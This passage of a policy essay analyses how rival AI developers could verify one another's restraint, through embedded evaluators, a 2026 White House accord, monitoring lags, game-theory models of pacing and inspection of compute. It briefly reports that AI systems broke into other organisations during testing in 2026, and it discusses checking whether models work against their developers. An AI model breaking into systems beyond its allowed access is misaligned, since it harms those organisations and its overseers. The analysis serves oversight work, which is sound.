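- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
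- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

Apollo's work could make OpenAI's silence more informative. A rival can take more reassurance from that silence if Apollo reports that OpenAI would probably notice a system working against it, and little if Apollo finds that OpenAI would often miss such behavior.

However, the agreements cover only one developer, and the four organisations are answering different questions. None of their answers would directly give a rival an estimate to compare with one for its own systems. OpenAI described the work as a first phase, with reports and further embedded work to follow.

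An embedded evaluator that can't publish would make little difference to A and B. A would understand its own systems better, but B would still be guessing, and better private evidence doesn't change the 25% cutoff. The evaluator's contract therefore matters as much as its access. The contract needs to give the evaluator the right to publish its main findings on a fixed date without the developer's permission, though the developer could reasonably ask it to leave out details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

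The same evaluator could also work inside several developers, run the same tests on each, and report its findings to all of them on the same day. METR seems well placed to do this, since it has investigated OpenAI's agents and estimated how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. But if every developer depended on one evaluator, an error in its methods would affect all of their estimates, and the developers might have no other source that could reveal it.

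#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. The accord is voluntary, and law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls its approach corporate self-policing.

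The board committees are the Accord's most useful feature for A and B. They give each company a small, named group that has to hear bad news and make sure someone deals with it. But under the Accord, A's auditor reports only to A's committee, and B learns at most that an audit took place.

The auditors also have a narrower task than estimating danger. They assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could pass because its controls reliably catch a badly misaligned system. Its rivals would then know that its controls worked, but not how much danger its next system would add.

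Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The signatories did promise to meet regularly and agree on standards, which could eventually give them a common scale.

The companies set dates for some of this work when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing controls, all by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim for their board committees to have met to review compliance. The dates make it easy to see which companies are on schedule, but a company can meet all of them without telling its rivals anything about the danger.

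The companies could get much more from the arrangement if every auditor sent a short summary of its findings to all six committees on the same day. The auditors could use a few agreed tests and state plainly whether each system had crossed an agreed threshold. Each committee would then know what the others had received. Lawyers would have to settle how much competitors may share, and some companies would worry that an attorney general could later use the summaries against them.

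The US government could also send the findings itself. Crowell & Moring report that in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. If the leading developers all take part, the government may be the only outsider that sees all of their systems. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February. That report could give developers a common view of the danger, but a vague one can do harm, as the last failure below shows.

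### How disclosure can fail

#### Publishing only some of the evidence

Suppose the danger from A's system is 25%, and A runs ten tests that each have a typical error of 2 points. If A publishes only the lowest result, the published figure will be about 22% on average. B can correct for the missing 3 points only if it knows that A ran ten tests and picked the lowest result.

B can't be sure which way A would want to skew the figure. A developer worried about its customers would publish the lowest result. One that planned to race might publish the highest, about 28%, hoping to persuade B to hold back. A disclosure should therefore give the total number of tests, and the developer and evaluator should decide which ones count before anyone sees the results.

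#### Captured evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access may become reluctant to embarrass it. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example suppresses half of its alarms, whatever the true danger. The alarms it publishes are as believable as before, because real and false alarms have fallen by the same proportion. But when the danger is high, B hears about it 45% of the time instead of 90%. A clean report is also less reassuring, because it leaves a 20% chance that the danger is high, compared with 5% when the evaluator is honest.

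B may not notice any of this, since it sees only the alarms the evaluator publishes. A rival that looks for signs of bias in the published reports could easily conclude that the evaluator is reliable.

Using several evaluators makes it more likely that a real danger is reported, but it also produces more false alarms. If A had four evaluators that each independently suppressed half of their alarms, at least one would raise an alarm 91% of the time when the danger was high, and 19% of the time when it was low. If B heard only that at least one of the four had raised an alarm, it would think there was a 68% chance that the danger was high, compared with 79% after an alarm from a single evaluator. B would learn more from knowing how many of the four had raised one. Evaluators with the same client may also be reluctant to report the same things, in which case adding more of them would help little.

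#### Reports nobody reads

If A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B's leadership has understood a report, A will race at a danger of 20%, even if the report is perfectly accurate and A's own board has studied all of it. Long technical reports make such doubt more likely. Rosenstock notes that good signals may need to be simple, while the situations AI developers need to describe are complicated.

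An evaluator can put the finding, the agreed scale and the recommendation on one page and leave the evidence for the engineers. It can also ask each board committee to confirm publicly, on a date named in the report, that it has discussed the finding. Everyone would see all the confirmations at the same time, so this wouldn't start another endless exchange of them.

#### A public estimate that is too low

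A careful evaluator can publish an honest estimate and still make restraint less likely. The table shows the cutoffs when private estimates have a typical error of 2 points. Each developer combines the published figure with its own test result and compares this combined estimate with the cutoff.

| Typical error of the published estimate | Cutoff if it is 20% | Cutoff if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
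| No published estimate | 25% | 25% |
| 10 points | 26% | 24% |
| 5 points | 34% | 16% |
| 4 points | 39% | 11% |
| 3 points | 40% | 10% |
| 2 points | 10% or 40% | 10% or 40% |

Suppose A's and B's tests both read 28%. With no published estimate, both would hold back. If an evaluator then publishes an estimate of 20%, accurate to 5 points, each developer's combined estimate falls only slightly, to about 27%, but the cutoff for holding back rises to 34%, so both race. As with the shared forecast, the published estimate changes their decisions mainly by making each expect the other to be less worried.

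Making the private estimate more accurate makes restraint harder at first. As the typical error falls from 5 points to 3, the cutoff rises from 34% to 40%. Mutual restraint becomes possible again only when the error drops below about 2.9 points. A published estimate of 30% has the opposite effect, and even a rough one makes restraint much easier.

The evaluator could address this by publishing a firm minimum, if the evidence is strong enough to rule out anything lower. For A and B, the publicly agreed minimum of 10% discussed earlier would be enough to make restraint possible. The evaluator can't solve the problem by staying silent whenever its estimate is low. If developers know that it publishes only high estimates, they will take silence to mean a low one. It also shouldn't inflate its figures, because B would soon stop believing them.

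## Verifying that the rival has really slowed down

Suppose an evaluator has published a trustworthy estimate of 20%, and the leaders of both A and B have read it. A still can't see what B is running in its data centres. B could announce that it is holding back, carry on training, and reveal the result a year later. No report about the danger can give A the two-thirds confidence it needs that B is really holding back.

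The monitoring lag is the time between a rival changing its pace and the other side finding out. A developer that has held back is harmed little if it learns within a week that its rival is racing, but after a year the contest may already be decided. So the next check is how quickly each side would find out.

### What a shorter lag is worth to A and B

So far, we have assumed that neither developer can see the other's choice in time to respond. Suppose instead that the race to the next system takes a year, with gains and losses building up evenly. If one developer races while the other holds back, the other finds out after six months and races for the rest of the year.

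Suppose the danger is 20%. If A holds back and B races, A gets half of −6 and half of −4, or −5. If A races and B holds back, B joins after six months, so A gets half of −1 and half of −4, or −2.5. Holding back leaves A worse off by only 1 if B is racing (−5 instead of −4), and better off by 2.5 if B is holding back too (0 instead of −2.5). A now needs to be only about 29% confident that B is holding back for holding back to be its better choice.

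| Time to discover a race | Required confidence at 20% | Cutoff with private evidence | Lowest danger at which mutual restraint is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (too late to respond) | 67% | 25% | 10% |
| 6 months | 29% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 3 months | 13% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 month | 4% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The third column gives the level of danger at which restraint becomes the better choice at even odds. This cutoff falls in proportion to the lag, so halving the lag lowers it by 12.5 points. The laboratory results suggested that making the evidence public would lower it by only about five. This rough calculation ignores what a developer might learn about the danger from seeing its rival race. But it suggests that A and B may gain more from being able to watch each other than from agreeing precisely on how great the danger is.

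The purpose of monitoring depends on the level of danger. At 20%, B gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so A needs monitoring only for reassurance. At 5%, B would gain 0.5 by racing if A never found out, but would lose 0.25 if A found out after six months. Monitoring then has to deter B, which it can do only if A would discover the race within eight months.

Some races may never be discovered. Because the payoffs build up evenly, only the average time to discovery matters, with a missed race counted as 12 months. A system that finds a race after three months but misses one in five is as good as one that always takes 4.8 months. Cutting the misses to one in ten would help as much as speeding up discovery from three months to less than two. Inspectors may therefore do more good by looking for unknown data centres than by watching the known ones ever more closely.

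### Pacing when new models stay secret for a time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a richer version of this problem, in which two firms can choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and of institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike, with a chance per unit of time of λ (the hazard). Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

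A firm that paces stays level with the threshold, so it keeps developing at speed *g*. Pacing is milder than what A and B do, which is to hold back the next system altogether.

If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, it determines which of three regimes the firms are in:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- **Between that level and (1 − *g*)α**, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
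- **Above (1 − *g*)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to negotiate a slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The firm earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing. Above 1, a firm gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows.

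These results assume that each firm always sees how capable the other is. The paper then adds a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with pacing, then races forever. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival therefore keeps pacing for a time *L*, which gives the first firm a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that the rival can't close.

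With a constant hazard, the value of cheating in this way works out as

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *x*) / (*r* − α + β*g* + λ) + *x* / (*r* − α + β + λ), where *x* = exp(−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*L*)

The first part is what the cheating firm earns before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Pacing is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)), which is 0.4 if *r* is 3. The firms can sustain pacing as long as *B*(*L*) is no greater than the value of pacing.

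| Hazard | Cheating, if discovered at once | Cheating, if never discovered | Pacing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.4 | 0.61 |

When the danger is greater, firms can take longer to detect cheating and still sustain pacing, because a firm that cheats puts more of its own future at risk. They can sustain pacing at any detection lag once the hazard reaches 1, but not even at a very short lag if the hazard is below 0.5.

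The time units are abstract, but for scale, a racing firm whose rival stood still would double its profits in about 0.35 units. The longest tolerable lags are therefore about 0.25, 0.75 and 1.8 times that doubling time. If the doubling took a year, they would be about three, nine and 21 months, but the firms would also be discounting the future at more than 100% a year, which is far too impatient. More patient firms could tolerate longer lags. At a hazard of 0.75, lowering the discount rate *r* from 3 to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.27 to 0.43 units.

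Faster safety research can substitute for faster monitoring. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag could then be any length, whereas before it could be at most 0.09.

Quick detection makes pacing possible for A and B but doesn't guarantee it, because with a lag, mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the hazard. In this model, hidden AI systems also create no risk until deployment, whereas the systems that broke into other organisations in 2026 mostly did so during testing. If secret development were dangerous from the start, a cheat would face the risk before earning any profit, which would probably make cheating less tempting than the table suggests.

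The paper points out that a developer might benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. A developer could do this by giving evaluators access to training, as OpenAI agreed to do in November.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

A developer might also be slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because the other firm is still racing.

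In the worked example, racing causes a disaster after one unit of time on average. For each unit of current profits, racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm, stopping together is worth 10, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never learns of it. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival, stopping first isn't worthwhile against a rival that races until it hears, so endless racing is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping is also an equilibrium, but neither firm can bring it about alone.

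With a delay of fifteen units, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster, yet the firm is still just willing to stop, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Quicker news rules out endless racing in this example, but each firm would then like the other to stop first, so both hold out for a while and carry the technology further than they would with instant news. They overshoot less when the news is quicker.

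So far both firms know that the other is rational, in the sense that it would stop once it learned that its rival had. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might instead be of a kind that never stops. How likely a firm thinks its rival is to be rational is its trust in the rival, and there are three zones:

- **Low trust.** No firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **Medium trust.** Rational firms may both stop at once on a known date, or may both race for ever.
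- **High trust.** A firm is willing to stop first and wait for a rational rival to follow, so endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises.

The boundaries move with the speed of the news, and in opposite directions. This table works them out for the same example.

| Average delay of news | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 7% | 30% |
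| 2 units | 9% | 17% |
| 1.25 units | 11% | 13% |
| 0.5 units | 18% | 8% |

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes four units of time to reach its rival, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, because racing on until proof arrives would be too dangerous. If the news takes two units, waiting for proof is safe enough to be tempting, so both firms wait, neither stops, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes half a unit, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow.

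Better monitoring therefore makes things worse when it shortens the detection delay to between about 2.3 and 0.56 units. Shortening the delay further doesn't guarantee that the firms stop, because at this level of trust even instant detection ensures only that two rational firms race forever at most about 30% of the time. If trust is below about 5%, no speed of detection helps.

The trust levels are so low because disaster in the example is close and a joint stop is worth so much. A and B have less lopsided payoffs and would need far more trust, but they too are tempted to wait for proof. Their required confidence fell from 67% to 29% only because a developer that discovered a race joined it for the rest of the year. Suppose that developer instead let its rival race for six months, confirm that the developer had stopped, and then stop as well. If B is holding back, A loses 0.5 by waiting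 for proof. If B is racing, A loses 1 by holding back at once. The odds are two to one again, so A needs to be 67% confident before it holds back immediately, however short the lag is.

This leaves B with a difficult choice if it catches A racing and A offers to stop. Accepting is better for B at that point, but if A expects B to accept, it has a strong incentive to delay its pause. It would be easier to remove that incentive by putting the inspectors in place before the pause begins, so that each side has proof from the first day that the other has slowed down.

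### The time left to respond

Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time two countries would have if they agreed to pause. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's advances (diffusion). If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so if it kept going it would take 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. Gan took the 12 months from a published scenario and derived the 81% from it, so neither figure is a measurement.

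During a pause, both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power from the outset and catches up with the leader in less time, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. It needs 12 months if it begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later, and 5.7 months if it begins two years later.

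The countries pay for monitoring, and each pays only while the cost is less than its gain from the agreement. In Gan's model, a country's payoff is 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1 for a race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. A country that advances secretly gives up a certain 2.5 for 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1 if it is, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. With Gan's assumed costs, the countries will no longer pay once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

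| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes an extra month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two extra months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan's payoffs and costs are illustrative, so the direction of each change matters more than the number of months. The shrinking depends only on a secret programme being able to use the chips installed during the pause. An agreement meant to last could require faster detection in its later years, set an earlier restart date, or limit the number of new chips.

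A 32% chance of being caught makes cheating unattractive to a country that calculates its interests as Gan does, but a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping the chance of success below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for.

Verification has less time to work when rivals are closer together. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost the agreement never starts. If the two are equal, the result depends on how long a secret lead must be to be decisive. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if that takes 12 months, but it can't hold at all if six months is enough. A and B resemble these near-equals, as do leading American developers that are only a few months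 apart.

Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is racing, and the inspectors catch nine races in ten but also flag one honest pause in 20. After an alarm, A should think there is a 67% chance that B is racing, so a third of alarms would be false. If A responded to every alarm by racing, it would sometimes end a pause that B was keeping. A second inspection would prevent many of these mistakes, but spending a month on it would shorten Gan's agreement by about four months.

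### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest thing to verify, because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies on this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban allows, so the treaty would stop developers from training frontier models and also from repeating work that is already well behind the frontier.

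To enforce this, the signatories would find existing chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and watch how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because remote checks are too immature and a chip's owner could decline to install them. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips will later allow fewer inspections.

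Chip inspectors would have more trouble checking how a developer uses a finished model that it hasn't released. The same data centre can run such a model for customers and to design its successor. The limits that companies proposed in late 2026 mostly concern how developers use unreleased models.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises five principles for a federal law that Amodei set out on 30 November. One is a deliberate limit on the pace of the most powerful models. The law could restrict the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, or forbid companies to train or deploy models beyond a given level of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let a regulator set the levels. Another principle is the 60-to-90-day wait described earlier, which the regulator could extend.

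OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they want limits on how far a superintelligent system can exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each threshold. They also asked for common industry standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. According to UA.News, they didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

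| Limit | What an inspector would need to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Where large groups of chips are, and what they are doing | Smaller runs produce better models each year |
| A cap on computing power for capability research | How a developer divides its chips between uses | Research, safety work and customers share the same chips |
| No model beyond a set capability without safeguards | Test results for unreleased models | The developer may have to build the model before anyone can measure it |
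| A wait before using a new model in research | Records of how staff and AI agents use the model | A short violation may be over before anyone looks |

An evaluator who checked the records once a month could miss the whole of a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic is trying. Reliable records would still allow a penalty afterwards, but a rival that wanted to respond in time would need an evaluator watching continuously. An ordinary inspection schedule fits more easily into a wait of 60 to 90 days.

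Limits based on capability also need a measure that everyone calculates the same way. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested it on 22 November as a common yardstick for the industry. According to UA.News, Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. An independent evaluator could solve that by running one secret set of texts through every model. Training that makes a model better at carrying out tasks but not much better at predicting text would be harder to deal with, because a developer could stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

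Verification is only worthwhile if the limit itself would help, which depends on who else accepts it. Gan tests a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, in which a leading country's researchers may use only models from some months earlier. Without a rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing, it raises the total chance from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up while both systems are at their most dangerous. That result assumes the follower's danger ends when the leader finishes. If each country's danger continues until its own development is complete, the rule helps slightly, lowering the total from 99% to 97%. These figures come from scenarios and don't estimate the effect of a 14- or 90-day wait. They are still a reason for Amodei to ask for a law that covers every American developer instead of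 relying on Anthropic's example.

### Hidden research and better algorithms

A developer that stops its large runs can still experiment on small ones. Anthropic did so openly during its six-week delay, and Amodei said this would make up for some of the lost time. A rival checking only for large runs would have seen a complete stop.

The limit of 16 chips would make a large hidden run slow. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the size the treaty bans, but only about a week to reach the size at which monitoring starts. A cheater could hide several groups of 16 chips, but would then have to keep more people quiet.

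Better algorithms weaken this protection every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a hidden group of 16 chips could take less than three months to train a model as capable as one at the banned size. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

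The same trend would shorten Gan's timeline. If a secret programme's algorithms became three times as efficient each year while its computing power doubled every six months, its effective computing power would double about every 3.3 months. That is close to the three-month case in the table, where the agreement fails eight months earlier.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting the research itself, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

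Limits on research are the weakest part of the treaty. Chips are easier to detect than ideas because they take up space and use electricity, while researchers can carry ideas in their heads. Even safety research may reveal a way to make models more capable. Companies A and B could choose a less intrusive option, allowing small experiments to continue but limiting the large runs that turn their results into a much stronger system. Each would finish the pause with some hidden improvements, so the agreement would also need rules for restarting. Otherwise, both would have a reason to prepare to scale up quickly as soon as the pause ended.

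### Secrets exposed by inspection

An inspector who can tell what a data centre is training may also learn how the training is done. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. Gan leaves this risk out of his calculations, but notes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

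Although his model omits the risk of leaks, it implies that the agreement would never start if that risk doubled the effective cost of each inspection. Leaks could also let the follower learn more from the leader, leaving less time to respond. A developer's secrets are its model weights and training methods. Anthropic gave protecting them as a reason for its own delay, so it would be unlikely to welcome a rival's engineers into its data centres.

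Each side needs answers to only a few narrow questions, however, such as whether a training run has passed the agreed size or whether anyone used a new model for research during the waiting period. A neutral inspector could look at everything and publish only those answers, so neither side would see the other's secrets. The developers would have to trust the inspector with their secrets, as they already trust outside evaluators. This would work better between companies in one country, where a court can punish an inspector who leaks, than between the United States and China.

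### Developers and states outside the arrangement

Even if A and B could verify each other perfectly, a third developer, C, might still race. Suppose C is certain to race and close enough to take the lead. A and B then face the full loss of 4 from falling behind even if both hold back and can verify it, so neither should hold back unless the danger is above 40%.

If C is further behind, they have some time. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a joint pause by the United States and China. Gan's estimate for a similar gap is longer, at 12 months, because it accounts for the follower having less to copy.

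Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same point in *How to pace the US frontier* to argue for slowing American companies first. If those companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models for distillation (training a model on another's output) and worse algorithms and models to steal. A limit on American developers alone would therefore slow developers elsewhere too, by an amount that depends on how much they rely on copying. In Gan's example, a follower that advances only through its own research catches up in six months instead of 12. Nobody outside China knows precisely where its leading companies fall between those cases.

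Scher and colleagues would deal with the remaining outsiders through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and as a last resort measures to disrupt a dangerous project. American companies can't do any of this themselves, but they could agree in advance to loosen their own limits if an evaluator finds that a developer outside the agreement is within, say, three months of the frontier. This condition would make the agreement easier to join, because members would not have to fear being overtaken while they kept their word. It would also give every member an interest in finding that an outsider was close, so the evaluator should not work for any of them.
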